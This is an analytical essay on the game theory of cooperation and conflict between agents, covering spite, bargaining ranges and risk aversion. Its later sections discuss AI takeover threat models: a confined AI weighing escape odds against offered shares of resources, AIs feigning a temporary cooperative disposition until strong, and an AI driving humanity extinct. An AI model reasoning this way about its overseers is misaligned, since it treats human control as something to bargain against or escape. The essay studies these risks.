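The agents can still make a deal if only one of them cares a lot about relative standing. If the first agent's *k* is 2 and the second's is 0.25, the first needs more than $8 and the second more than $2.40, so they could split the money $9 to $3. The agent that cares more about relative standing gets the larger share because it would otherwise refuse.

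When the product is exactly 1, the agents' interests are again exactly opposed. For example, if the first agent has a *k* of 2 and the second has a *k* of 0.5, the second agent's utility is always −0.5 times the first's. This is a rescaled zero-sum game of the kind Adler and his co-authors describe.

When the product is above 1, the agents may benefit from destroying what they have. Suppose two agents with a *k* of 2 own $10 each, which gives each a utility of 10 − 20 = −10. If they both burn a dollar, each has a utility of 9 − 18 = −9, which is a Pareto improvement by their own preferences. They can therefore gain from a joint plan, but few people who expect intelligence to bring cooperation have this kind of plan in mind.

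The same preferences change the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, in which mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection paid 1 each. If both players have a *k* of 0.5, these outcomes are worth 1.5 and 0.5, so they still benefit from cooperating. If *k* is 1, both outcomes are worth zero. If *k* is 2, mutual cooperation is worth −3 and mutual defection −1, so both players prefer mutual defection and no longer face a dilemma. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies the opposite attitude, in which each player values its own payoff plus α times the other's, and α must be at least zero, which rules out spite. With the payoffs above, a player whose α is greater than 2/3 does better by cooperating whatever the other player does.

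It can be hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they have such preferences. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) shows that under certain conditions, people who care about what others get behave in a competitive market exactly as if they cared only about their own consumption. An envious shopper can't change her neighbour's income much by buying different bread. But her envy may still affect whether the market serves everyone well. A standard theorem holds that competitive markets can reach any outcome on the Pareto frontier after a suitable redistribution of wealth. According to the same paper, the theorem still holds for people who care about the final distribution of goods, as long as extra resources can be divided to benefit everyone. In the two-agent example, this requires the product of the *k* values to be less than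 1.

Agents that care about relative standing in one area can cooperate in another. Two runners who care only about which of them wins a race can still save money by sharing a taxi to the stadium.

### Spite and revenge

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes agents that want to harm others in general, those who have wronged them, or members of a particular group. An agent that punishes a cheat only to deter future cheating is not spiteful in this sense.

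Economists have tested for spite with the joy-of-destruction game. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews these experiments. In the game's basic form, two anonymous players each decide whether to destroy some of the other's money, and neither gains money by doing so. Across many such experiments, people destroyed money about 30% of the time when they could. In the original study, by Abbink and Sadrieh, the rate was 8.5% when victims could see who was responsible and almost 40% when the money might also have disappeared by chance, which gave players an excuse.

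Some of this destruction comes from fear rather than spite. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which each player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and make the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. In a similar experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, about half the players struck first when both could strike, compared with 4% when only one could. When the researchers offered a way to defend against attack, most of the players who had struck chose the defence instead. These people would presumably have cooperated if they had felt safe. In other experiments, some people destroyed money even when they had nothing to fear, at rates of 11% and 15.5%.

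The experiments suggest that mild spite is common, but they give little evidence of whether people are spiteful enough to make cooperation worthless. When destruction is free, anyone with a *k* above zero will choose it. In one version, players had to pay $1 for every $5 they destroyed, and about a quarter still did so when they could hide it. If spite was their only motive, their *k* was at least 0.2. But two people with a *k* of exactly 0.2 would both gain from a joint profit if each got more than a sixth of it. Macé and his co-authors think that a general wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans.

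They think vengefulness is much more common. Suppose two farmers could each save $500 a year by sharing a well, but one would give up $1,200 a year to avoid sharing anything with the man who once poisoned her dog. Even if he gave her his entire saving, she would be $200 worse off. Without the grudge, sharing the well would benefit both of them.

An unwillingness to forgive can deter wrongdoing, but once someone has done wrong, it can prevent agreements that would benefit both sides. According to a research review cited by Macé and colleagues, people taking revenge don't seem to be thinking about deterrence, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accepts that sustaining cooperation often requires a willingness to punish, but calls vengefulness a crude way to do this and prefers punishments that do no unnecessary damage.

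Spite can also benefit an agent. In the $12 example, an agent with a *k* of 2 would refuse any share below $8, so a selfish partner who knew this would have to offer at least $8. Macé and his co-authors give this as one reason spite might develop in AI systems, since others may give in to an agent they believe is willing to accept large losses in a conflict. But two agents with a *k* of 2 would get nothing from each other, because each would refuse less than $8 of the $12.

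### When agents prefer conflict to a settlement

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is a 2022 post by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. It calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. Most of the account concerns why capable agents might still fail to reach that outcome, but Clifton and his co-authors also consider conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite, an unwillingness to forgive, and a dislike of compromise for its own sake. Agents with these preferences may find conflict less costly, or not costly at all. They think conflict is unlikely to be entirely costless for the agents in it, but they worry that such preferences make it more attractive compared with a settlement.

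Suppose two agents dispute $10. If they fight, they destroy $4 and have an equal chance of winning the remaining $6, so each would get $3 on average. Two selfish agents would both prefer any settlement that gave each of them more than $3, so the first agent's share could be anything between $3 and $7.

If both have a *k* of 0.5, each values the fight at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and needs more than $4.33 to prefer a settlement, so the first agent's share must be between $4.33 and $5.67. The range of acceptable settlements has shrunk from $4 to about $1.33. Both agents still prefer an even split to fighting, but if they don't know exactly what the other will accept, they are more likely to make demands that the other rejects. If *k* is 1, there is no settlement that both prefer to fighting, and if *k* is above 1, both would rather fight than split the money equally.

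A dislike of compromise works differently. Suppose neither agent minds the other having money, but each finds any settlement humiliating and would pay $1 to avoid the humiliation. Each then needs more than $4 to gain from settling, so the first agent's share must be between $4 and $6. If each would pay $2 to avoid the humiliation, each needs more than $5, and they can't both gain from a settlement.

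Agents with this dislike will settle if conflict is destructive enough. If a fight destroyed $8 of the $10, each could expect only $1 from it, so both would gain from settling unless they found the humiliation at least as bad as losing $4. But agents with a *k* of 1 would have no acceptable settlement however much the fight destroyed, because they would expect to lose equal amounts, which would leave neither behind. Concern for relative standing is therefore a more serious obstacle to settlement than dislike of humiliation, at least in this simple example.

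### Help that brings the helper nothing

Cooperation can also fail because one side has nothing that the other wants. Suppose some travellers need to cross a mountain, and only a hermit knows a safe route. The information is worth $1,000 to them, and he would need an hour to explain it. But he has no use for money and values only his solitude, so if he helped, he would lose an hour alone and get nothing he values in return.

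The hermit has nothing against the travellers and wouldn't mind if they found the route by themselves, so this isn't spite. Their interests also aren't exactly opposed. If the hour has a utility of 1 to him and the route has a utility of 100 to them, helping lowers his utility by 1 and raises theirs by 100. But the travellers can't pass any of their gain to him in a form he values. If he lost nothing by helping, he would still gain nothing, and whether he helped would depend on his attitude to strangers.

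Intelligence may help the travellers here, because they might realize that they can offer the hermit more solitude, for example by putting up a sign that sends other people another way. If the sign saved him more than an hour of company, both sides would gain. A clever person can often find something to offer, but only if the other party wants something that others can supply. If the hermit were already as solitary as he could be, the travellers would have nothing to trade, however clever they were.

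Agents with modest wants can be much easier to deal with, because they have a reason to cooperate with anyone who can satisfy those wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some unintended preferences in AI systems may take very little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them could needlessly make a cooperative situation adversarial. The post proposes that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously, and provided this doesn't make the system much less useful or risk making it more ambitious.

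### The costs of making a deal

Even when a plan would benefit everyone, the agents have to agree on it and check that others are doing their part. Economists call the costs of doing so transaction costs. If these cost agent *i* an amount *c*ᵢ, the agent gains from a plan *x* only if

*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢ > *d*ᵢ.

In the car-sharing example from the first section, the driver gained $3 a day and the passenger gained $5. Suppose a lawyer would charge them $400 to write an agreement. Together they save $8 a day, so they need 50 days to recover the fee. If the passenger is moving away in 40 days, they will save only $320, and no way of dividing the fee leaves both better off. If he is moving in 60 days, the driver will save $180 and the passenger $300. The driver would lose $20 if they split the fee equally, but both would gain if she paid $160 and he paid $240.

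When the gain from cooperating is small, checking what others say can also cost more than the gain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a used car whose seller knows more about its condition than the buyer. The buyer can't simply take the seller's word that the car is sound. Suppose the seller would accept $5,000, and the car would be worth $5,300 to the buyer if it were sound. If an inspection costs $400, it would more than use up the $300 gain from the sale, so they have nothing to gain from making the deal safely, even if the seller is honest.

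An agent may also refuse a profitable deal because it would strengthen a rival. Suppose two phone manufacturers could each earn $3 million by sharing a patent, but sharing it would reduce the first company's chance of winning a later $100 million contract from 50% to 45%. The first company would lose an expected $5 million on the contract, so the deal would leave it $2 million worse off. The second company would be $8 million better off.

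This can happen even if neither company resents the other's success. Because both care only about money, the second company can fix the problem by paying the first $5 million, which would leave each with an expected gain of $3 million. But such payments only work when the rival can offer something that matters as much as the future contest. A country that feared a later invasion would probably not accept $5 million to help its enemy build better missiles.

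### How competition could produce spite

The way agents are selected may make them spiteful. Macé and colleagues worry about training that keeps whichever AI system scores highest, because a system can then succeed by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. A system that has learned to want the others to do badly may therefore do well.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the same problem in tournaments that researchers hold to find cooperative strategies, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose one entrant has 300 points, another has 310, and the first can give up 1 point to make the second lose 100. If the organizers reward only the highest score, the first entrant would win the tournament by doing this, 299 to 210. If they instead paid $1 per point, doing this would cost the first entrant $1.

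Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, but the organizers rank it only against members of its own. An entrant then has no reason to harm its opponents, because their scores can't affect its rank. But each entrant faces only about half as many opponents, so the organizers learn less about how good it is.

Biologists and economists have found a similar effect in models of evolution. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which an agent's "degree of spite" is the multiple of its opponent's payoff that is subtracted from its own, like *k* above. In the standard model, strategies spread according to how well they do compared with the whole population, which rules out spite. Morgan and Steiglitz instead let a strategy spread according to how much it beats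 its current opponent by. An agent that gives up 1 to reduce its opponent's payoff by 5 moves ahead by 4, so selection favours it. This amounts to selecting agents as if they had a *k* of 1, the value at which a joint surplus stops being worth anything to either of them.

The effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. Suppose selection among *N* agents depends on how far each is ahead of the average of the others. Harming one rival by 5 lowers that average by 5/(*N* − 1), so an agent benefits from giving up 1 to do so only if there are fewer than six agents. In effect, each agent has a *k* of 1/(*N* − 1) towards each rival. With two agents, *k* is 1 and they can't both gain by cooperating. With three, *k* is 0.5, and any two can gain by working together, partly at the expense of the third. With 101 agents, *k* is only 0.01.

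Models and tournaments broadly support the idea that spite is less advantageous in larger groups. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the evolution of strategies in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. When selection is strong, spite becomes less common as the population grows. Oesterheld also expects spite to be less advantageous in larger tournaments, unless only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognize each other. Their encounters are then effectively zero-sum, however many others take part.

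Macé and his co-authors also think AI systems could learn spite by imitating vengeful people, or by learning a useful habit of punishment and applying it too widely. In their example, agents cooperate during training because each would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again. If no agent betrays another, none carries out the threat, so the training does nothing to discourage excessively harsh punishment.

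All of this makes it plausible that competition could produce spiteful AI systems, but isn't strong evidence that it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as largely unanswered the question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. If they are, more capable systems would not necessarily be less spiteful, since the competition that made them capable could also have made them spiteful.

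### How often these cases arise

Optimists can reply that most real interactions involve a mixture of common and opposed interests. In a talk abstract from Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro calls this mixture "co-opetition" and sees it throughout economics and biology. He also argues that conflict between very capable machines would be wasteful, because each would make itself so complicated that its competitors would have to use resources just to understand it. This waste would give all of them a reason to find a peaceful alternative.

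*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up helping each other, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. It sees no reason to expect anything different between humans and AGI.

People also tend to see less room for agreement than there is. Negotiators often assume that whatever benefits the other side must hurt their own, a mistake psychologists call the fixed-pie error. For example, the cooks who need different parts of an egg might quarrel over the eggs because neither has asked what the other is making. More intelligent negotiators should make this mistake less often, so in these cases intelligence would lead to more cooperation.

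This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that agents with different goals must be enemies. Goals are rarely exactly opposed, and most people don't seem spiteful enough to refuse a reasonable share of a joint profit. But correcting an agent's mistaken belief that it has nothing to gain from cooperating is different from changing the preferences of an agent that really has nothing to gain.

Omohundro's argument about waste also assumes that the machines mind wasting resources. Two agents with a *k* of 1 would not mind if they both wasted the same amount. Indifference, one of the three peaceful results in the forum post, involves no cooperation. Agents may ignore each other because neither has anything the other wants.

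The examples from nature are also a limited guide to agents that people build. In the post, every agent is powerful, so it doesn't cover cases where one can take what it wants from the others. Animals that have lived alongside each other for a long time are a selected group, because we can no longer observe the species that others wiped out.

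## Unrelated goals that need the same resources

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Both could get their way, because everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, she writes, the two agents are probably at odds, even though neither cares about energy for its own sake.

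Suppose one agent wants to paint 100 objects, another wants to cut the same objects into cubes, and painting or cutting an object takes one unit of energy. With 200 units, both agents can finish. With 100 units, each object that one agent paints leaves the other with enough energy to cut one fewer. Once they are using all the energy, neither can do more unless the other does less, even though neither opposes the other's goal.

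Agents with unrelated goals may still gain from working together when they need the same resources. Suppose one agent wants red objects, the other wants cubes, and they have 120 units of energy between them. Painting or cutting an object takes one unit, but a shared machine could do both in one pass for 1.5 units. If they split the energy evenly and work separately, they get 60 red objects and 60 cubes. If they share the machine, they get 80 red cubes, which is better for both. They could not both gain this way if one wanted everything red and the other wanted everything blue. Even with compatible goals, each agent would do better still with all 120 units, since that is enough to finish its own project. Whether it settles for 80 depends on what it would get without cooperating.

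### Why so many goals need resources

Bostrom argues that with mature technology, an agent could use matter, energy and time for almost any purpose, so agents with very different final goals would all have reason to collect them. He includes agents whose goals sound modest. One that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences for it, or computers to plan how best to use the planet. He also expects collecting resources from space to keep getting easier, so that even a small benefit could justify collecting more.

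His argument mostly concerns a single superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. He accepts that competition complicates it, because a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that nobody fully understands how an agent should act when it is unsure whether powerful rivals exist.

Grace exempts from the argument agents that are easily satisfied or that care only about the near future. She also doubts that real systems will pursue their goals as relentlessly as the argument assumes. A machine could make a supermarket chain more profitable by planning and forecasting much as a good manager does, without looking for every way to raise profits. Such a machine might never compete for most of the resources that would help it. The calculations below cover agents that take every such opportunity, which are the hardest to satisfy.

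### The bargaining range

When two agents want the same resource and no court or government can divide it for them, they may fight if they can't agree. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, works out which peaceful divisions both sides would prefer to fighting.

Call the agents A and B, and let the resource have size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes the whole resource. Fighting itself causes a loss of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured in units of the resource. For now, suppose each agent values every unit of the resource equally.

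A expects to get *p* from the fight and pays *a*, so its fallback is worth *p* − *a*. B's fallback is worth 1 − *p* − *b*. If they settle and A gets a share *x*, B gets 1 − *x*. A gains from this if *x* > *p* − *a*. B gains if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* < *p* + *b*. So both gain if

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the fight. If A has a 70% chance of winning and the fight would cost each side 0.1, both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. As fighting gets cheaper, the range shrinks:

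| Cost of fighting to each side | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting | Total gain from settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

When fighting uses up no resources, a settlement that gives A exactly 0.7 leaves both agents as well off as fighting would. Any other division leaves one of them worse off.

A's chance of winning affects where the range lies but not how wide it is, unless the end of the scale cuts the range off. If A's chance rose to 90% and the costs stayed at 0.1, the range would be 0.8 to 1. A stronger agent can therefore demand more, but how much the two can gain by avoiding a fight depends on the cost of fighting.

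Fearon points out that the costs of fighting in this model are relative to what the agents are fighting over. Two countries with little to gain from conquering each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do little damage. Suppose a fight would cost each side $1 million. If they are fighting over $10 million, settling saves them a combined 20% of the prize. If they are fighting over $1 billion, it saves them only 0.2%. Agents with enormous ambitions may therefore care very little about the damage that a settlement would avoid. But if Omohundro is right about how wasteful conflict between very capable machines would be, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting will stay wide.

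The result assumes that the agents don't enjoy fighting, that they can divide the resource as finely as they like, and that neither seeks risk. Agents may still fail to agree on a settlement within the range, for example because both overestimate their chances of winning.

### Agents that value each unit less, or more, than the last

Few agents value every unit of a resource equally. A farmer irrigates her best field first, so the second half of a reservoir is worth less to her than the first. Economists call such an agent risk-averse because it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Its utility function is concave, which means that each additional unit adds less utility than the one before.

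The opposite shape, which gets steeper as it rises, is convex, and an agent with convex utility is risk-seeking. Suppose an agent wants as many direct links as possible between relay stations. With 100 stations it can make 4,950 links, but with 50 only 1,225, about a quarter as many. If it cares only about the average number of links, it would therefore rather toss a coin for all 100 stations than take 50.

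To see how much the shape matters, suppose two agents with equal chances of winning dispute one unit of a resource, and that fighting costs nothing. An agent's utility from a share *s* could be the square root of *s*, *s* itself, or *s* squared:

| Utility from a share *s* | Value of an equal split | Value of fighting | Sure share worth as much as fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* (concave) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
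| *s* (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *s*² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Two agents with square-root utility gain a lot by splitting the resource, even though the fight would destroy nothing. Each would accept any share above 0.25, so the bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Fearon makes the same point about countries, where two risk-averse leaders can both gain from a settlement even if war would destroy nothing.

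Two agents with linear utility are in the position of A and B above. By settling, they can save only the resources that a fight would use up or destroy, which here are zero.

If both agents have squared utility, each would need more than 71% of the resource to prefer a settlement, and they can't both have that. The fight has to be quite destructive before an equal split becomes attractive. If it destroys a fraction *d* of the resource, the winner gets 1 − *d*, so fighting is worth

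(1 − *d*)²/2

to each agent. This is more than the 0.25 that each gets from an equal split as long as *d* is below about 29%. Unequal splits don't help, because any split that is better than equal for one agent is worse for the other.

These agents can still gain from cooperating, because they can toss a coin for the whole resource. The toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, whereas a fight that destroyed 10% of the resource would give each 0.405. A lottery with the same odds as a destructive fight gives each agent the same chance of winning, but the winner gets the resource undamaged. Any two agents that always want more of the resource therefore do better with the lottery, whatever the shape of their utility. Like the hot-dog vendors, they need a binding agreement. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families and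 avoid costly wars.

Agents whose utility curves have different shapes can sometimes agree on a fixed split instead of a lottery. Suppose the agent building relay stations has squared utility, its opponent has square-root utility, and the alternative is a fight with even odds that destroys no resources. The first agent needs more than 71% of the resources to prefer a split, and the second needs more than 25%, so a split of 73% to 27% leaves both slightly better off than fighting. The agent that dislikes risk accepts a smaller share to avoid a gamble that the other would have enjoyed.

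*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of university lecture notes, examines how fond of risk two countries can be before they have no acceptable division. One country has a 40% chance of winning, and war costs each side a fifth of the utility of total victory. Each country's utility is its share raised to some power, and the power is the same for both. The notes plot the bargaining ranges, which work out as follows:

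| Power | First country's share that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (risk-averse) | 4% to 84% |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 20% to 60% |
| 1.5 (mildly risk-seeking) | 34% to 46% |
| 2 (strongly risk-seeking) | none |

A mild taste for risk only narrows the range, as long as war is costly enough.

### Agents that need very little

Some agents can get everything they want from a small amount of a resource. Suppose one agent needs a tenth of the disputed unit and has no use for more, while the other has linear utility. A fight would destroy nothing, and each would have an even chance of winning. If they settle and the first takes its tenth, it gets everything it wants for certain instead of half the time. The second gets 0.9 instead of an average of 0.5. This gain is much larger than any in the previous examples, and it arises because the first agent doesn't need most of what it would be fighting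 for.

Agents with limited goals may be less common than they seem, because a goal that sounds limited may still give an agent a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources, it has no reason to stop.

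An agent that wants extra resources only to make success more certain would take the whole universe if nobody could stop it, but it would not risk much to get it, so it isn't hard to bargain with. Suppose one unit of resources gives it a 90% chance of success, two units 99% and three units 99.9%. If it has an even chance of winning a fight for the whole universe and gets nothing if it loses, fighting gives it about a 50% chance of success. Accepting a single unit instead would give it a 90% chance.

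Agents that care only about the near future should also be easy to satisfy, because conquest takes time. In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon compares such an agent to an addict who never thinks past the next dose. She doubts that designers could rely on this. An agent that measured time by a clock might tamper with the clock, and one with a better understanding of time might devote itself to inventing a time machine.

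### Agents that need more than half

Suppose two space agencies have 10 tonnes of fuel between them, and each needs 6 tonnes to launch its only rocket and has no use for less. An equal split would be worthless to both, and any other division would let at most one of them launch.

If they fight on equal terms and the fight spoils 3 tonnes, the winner still has 7 and can launch. Each agency has a 50% chance of launching, the same as if they tossed a coin for the fuel. Tossing the coin would save 3 tonnes, but neither agency has any use for them. So a lottery benefits them only if the fight would spoil more than 4 tonnes, or if they care about something else that the fight would damage. This is an exception to the rule that lotteries beat destructive fights, because these agents don't always want more fuel.

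AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, part of an online textbook, lists three factors that might lead AI agents to fight each other or people, one of which is a dispute over something the parties cannot divide. Fearon doubts that such disputes explain many wars. Countries usually disagree about several things at once, so one side can give way on a border in return for money or a trade agreement. Even in the quarrel over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in principle have taken turns. Domestic politics ruled that out, and Fearon suspects that something similar is usually the real obstacle in such cases.

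His reply works well for countries because they want many different things, but less well for an agent with a single final goal. A space agency that cares only about launching its rocket has no use for money that can't buy more fuel. Intelligence can help, for example if the engineers redesign one of the rockets to fly on 4 tonnes, but physics also limits which redesigns are possible.

### Satiable and risk-averse AI systems

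Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this reasoning to an AI system that is indifferent to people and might be able to overpower them, but can't be sure of it. He argues that what matters is how it values cooperation compared with both successful and failed aggression. If these are worth *C*, *S* and *F* to the AI, and it thinks aggression would succeed with probability *q*, then it prefers to cooperate if

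*C* > *qS* + (1 − *q*)*F*.

Shulman suggests that if people can't build AI systems that are reliably safe, they might reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also make binding promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

How much people would have to offer depends heavily on the shape of the AI's utility. In an example from Salamon, a confined AI thinks it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape, and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If failure leaves the AI with nothing and it trusts the offer completely, it needs more than these shares of the universe to cooperate:

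| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

Square-root utility greatly reduces how much of the universe it takes to satisfy the AI when a takeover would probably fail, but an AI with an 80% chance of success would still want nearly two thirds. To be easy to bargain with, an agent must therefore not only be risk-averse but also get most of what it could ever want from a small amount. Salamon describes an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. The AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of having everything if a trillionth is enough to reach the maximum, but it will prefer the gamble if reaching the maximum would take the whole universe.

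*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have a utility function that levels off quickly. If *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, its utility is

1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

This utility approaches 1 as the AI gets richer but never reaches it, and the first $394 already provides 98% of the maximum. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make cooperation more attractive than attempting a takeover. An AI with linear utility and the same chance of success would need more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

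The promised payment has to be more likely than a successful takeover. If the AI thought it had a 52% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of being paid, no payment would be large enough to dissuade it. This kind of bargaining therefore only works while the AI is unsure that a takeover would succeed.

Risk aversion can make an AI unwilling to gamble for more resources, but too much of it can also make the AI dangerous. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI that would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI that cared about human welfare and feared the worst outcomes strongly enough might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something worse.

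### Which shapes to expect

The shape of an agent's utility over resources depends on how it values results and how many results each extra unit of resources produces. Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible on average. If every tonne of ore yields the same number of paperclips, its utility is linear in ore. If it mines the richest ore first, later tonnes yield fewer paperclips and its utility is concave. If it needs 1,000 tonnes to build a factory before it can make any paperclips, it is in the same position as the space agencies until it has that much ore. A single final goal can therefore make an agent risk-seeking when it has few resources and risk-averse when it has many.

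Intelligence does not remove these differences. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that if an AI wants to maximize its average number of paperclips, and resources convert into paperclips at a constant rate, it will be risk-neutral about resources as long as it understands this and acts on it. A less intelligent machine might settle for a small share because it wrongly believes that extra resources would do it little good, and correcting that mistake would make it harder to satisfy.

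Shulman is more optimistic about the goals that AI systems are likely to have. In the abstract of *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claims that, with a narrow class of exceptions, agents with many different utility functions will be risk-averse about resources. Salamon says more cautiously that there is "some argument" that this is true "in some sense" of most AI systems people could design.

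Part of her argument concerns AI systems that want far more than the known universe could supply. Suppose an AI wants up to 10²⁰⁰ copies of its genome, and thinks there is a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it enough resources to make them. Almost all of its expected utility then comes from that possibility, so it mainly wants to do physics experiments. Doubling its share of the universe would probably not double its chance of a breakthrough, so it might prefer a smaller, guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything.

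This argument is ingenious but conjectural. Nobody knows how the chance of discovering such physics would grow with the resources devoted to it. If the decisive experiment needed an accelerator the size of a galaxy, the AI would need a minimum amount of resources to run it, and might prefer to gamble on getting them.

Salamon also appeals to human preferences, reporting that most people who were asked to choose preferred a certain happy life to a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years. That is reasonable evidence about people, but weak evidence about machines with arbitrary goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse rather than relying on them to be so by default. It reports early experiments in which language models that learned risk aversion from small gambles also applied it to enormous ones, substantially but imperfectly. These results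 concern what developers might be able to instil on purpose.

*Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book on superintelligence, is more pessimistic. It argues that a superintelligent AI would have a great many strange preferences, at least some of which no amount of resources would satisfy, and so would prefer a universe that it doesn't have to share. But an agent can prefer the whole universe to half of it without being willing to gamble for it. An agent with square-root utility, for example, would accept a quarter of the universe rather than fight for all of it at even odds.

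Whether an agent with many goals prefers a settlement to a fight depends on how much weight it gives the open-ended ones. Suppose an AI has some modest goals that need almost no resources and are worth 10 to it in total, and one open-ended goal that is worth 1 if it gets the whole universe and proportionally less if it gets a smaller share. An all-or-nothing fight with even odds is worth 5.5, so the AI would rather accept a tiny share, which is worth just over 10. If the modest goals are worth 1 and the open-ended goal is worth up to 10, the fight is still worth 5.5, but the AI needs more than 45% of the universe to prefer a settlement. Nobody has a good way to estimate these weights for an AI that doesn't exist yet. There is also no agreed way to count goals, so it is hard to say what "most" of them are like.

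A better argument for expecting few risk-seeking agents is that they tend to lose everything. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets until he has nothing left, and doubts that many leaders have been like this. An agent with squared utility would accept an even chance of doubling its resources or losing them all. After ten such bets, it has only 1 chance in 1,024 of having anything left. But if 1,024 agents each made ten of these bets, about one would probably survive, with 1,024 times its original resources.

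## Cooperation between agents of unequal power

A gambler that wins ten double-or-nothing bets in a row has less need to bargain than before. It may now be able to take what an ordinary neighbour has. If so, the neighbour has to offer at least as much as the gambler could get by force. Greater intelligence on the stronger side can raise that minimum, because being good at finding ways to reach a goal includes being good at taking things.

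### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI system to treat people well. The system might find it useful to do so, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each way is insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent system, unless its designers plan for it and the right conditions hold.

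Treating people well is useful when they can return the favour or punish mistreatment. *Benevolence* (2012), a LessWrong reference article by Fox and other editors, lists several reasons to do so, including an immediate return, a good reputation, and life in a society that rewards cooperation. All of these depend on what other people can do. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because her customers count it has no reason to give it to a customer who can't count. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Fox argued that people may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligent system. His example was the way people treat horses.

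A lasting disposition to cooperate would continue to protect people after they had lost the power to reward or punish an AI system. A system that needed people's trust might have reason to acquire such a disposition, just as Bostrom's agent adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will deal with it. A system already strong enough to do without people would lack this reason. A weaker system might have it, but if people could not tell a lasting disposition from one that lapses once the system becomes strong, the system could gain the same trust by adopting the temporary one.

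People sometimes begin by helping others for advantage and end up caring about them. The LessWrong article associates this change with Immanuel Kant and doubts that a sufficiently powerful AI would undergo it, because agents usually have reason to protect their final goals, as Bostrom also argues. Cannon objects that human minds and existing computer programs contain competing goals whose influence shifts with context, and he questions whether an inflexible mind would count as superintelligent. This is a fair objection to treating every AI as an agent with one fixed goal, but flexibility alone isn't much reassurance, because goals can also shift away from benevolence.

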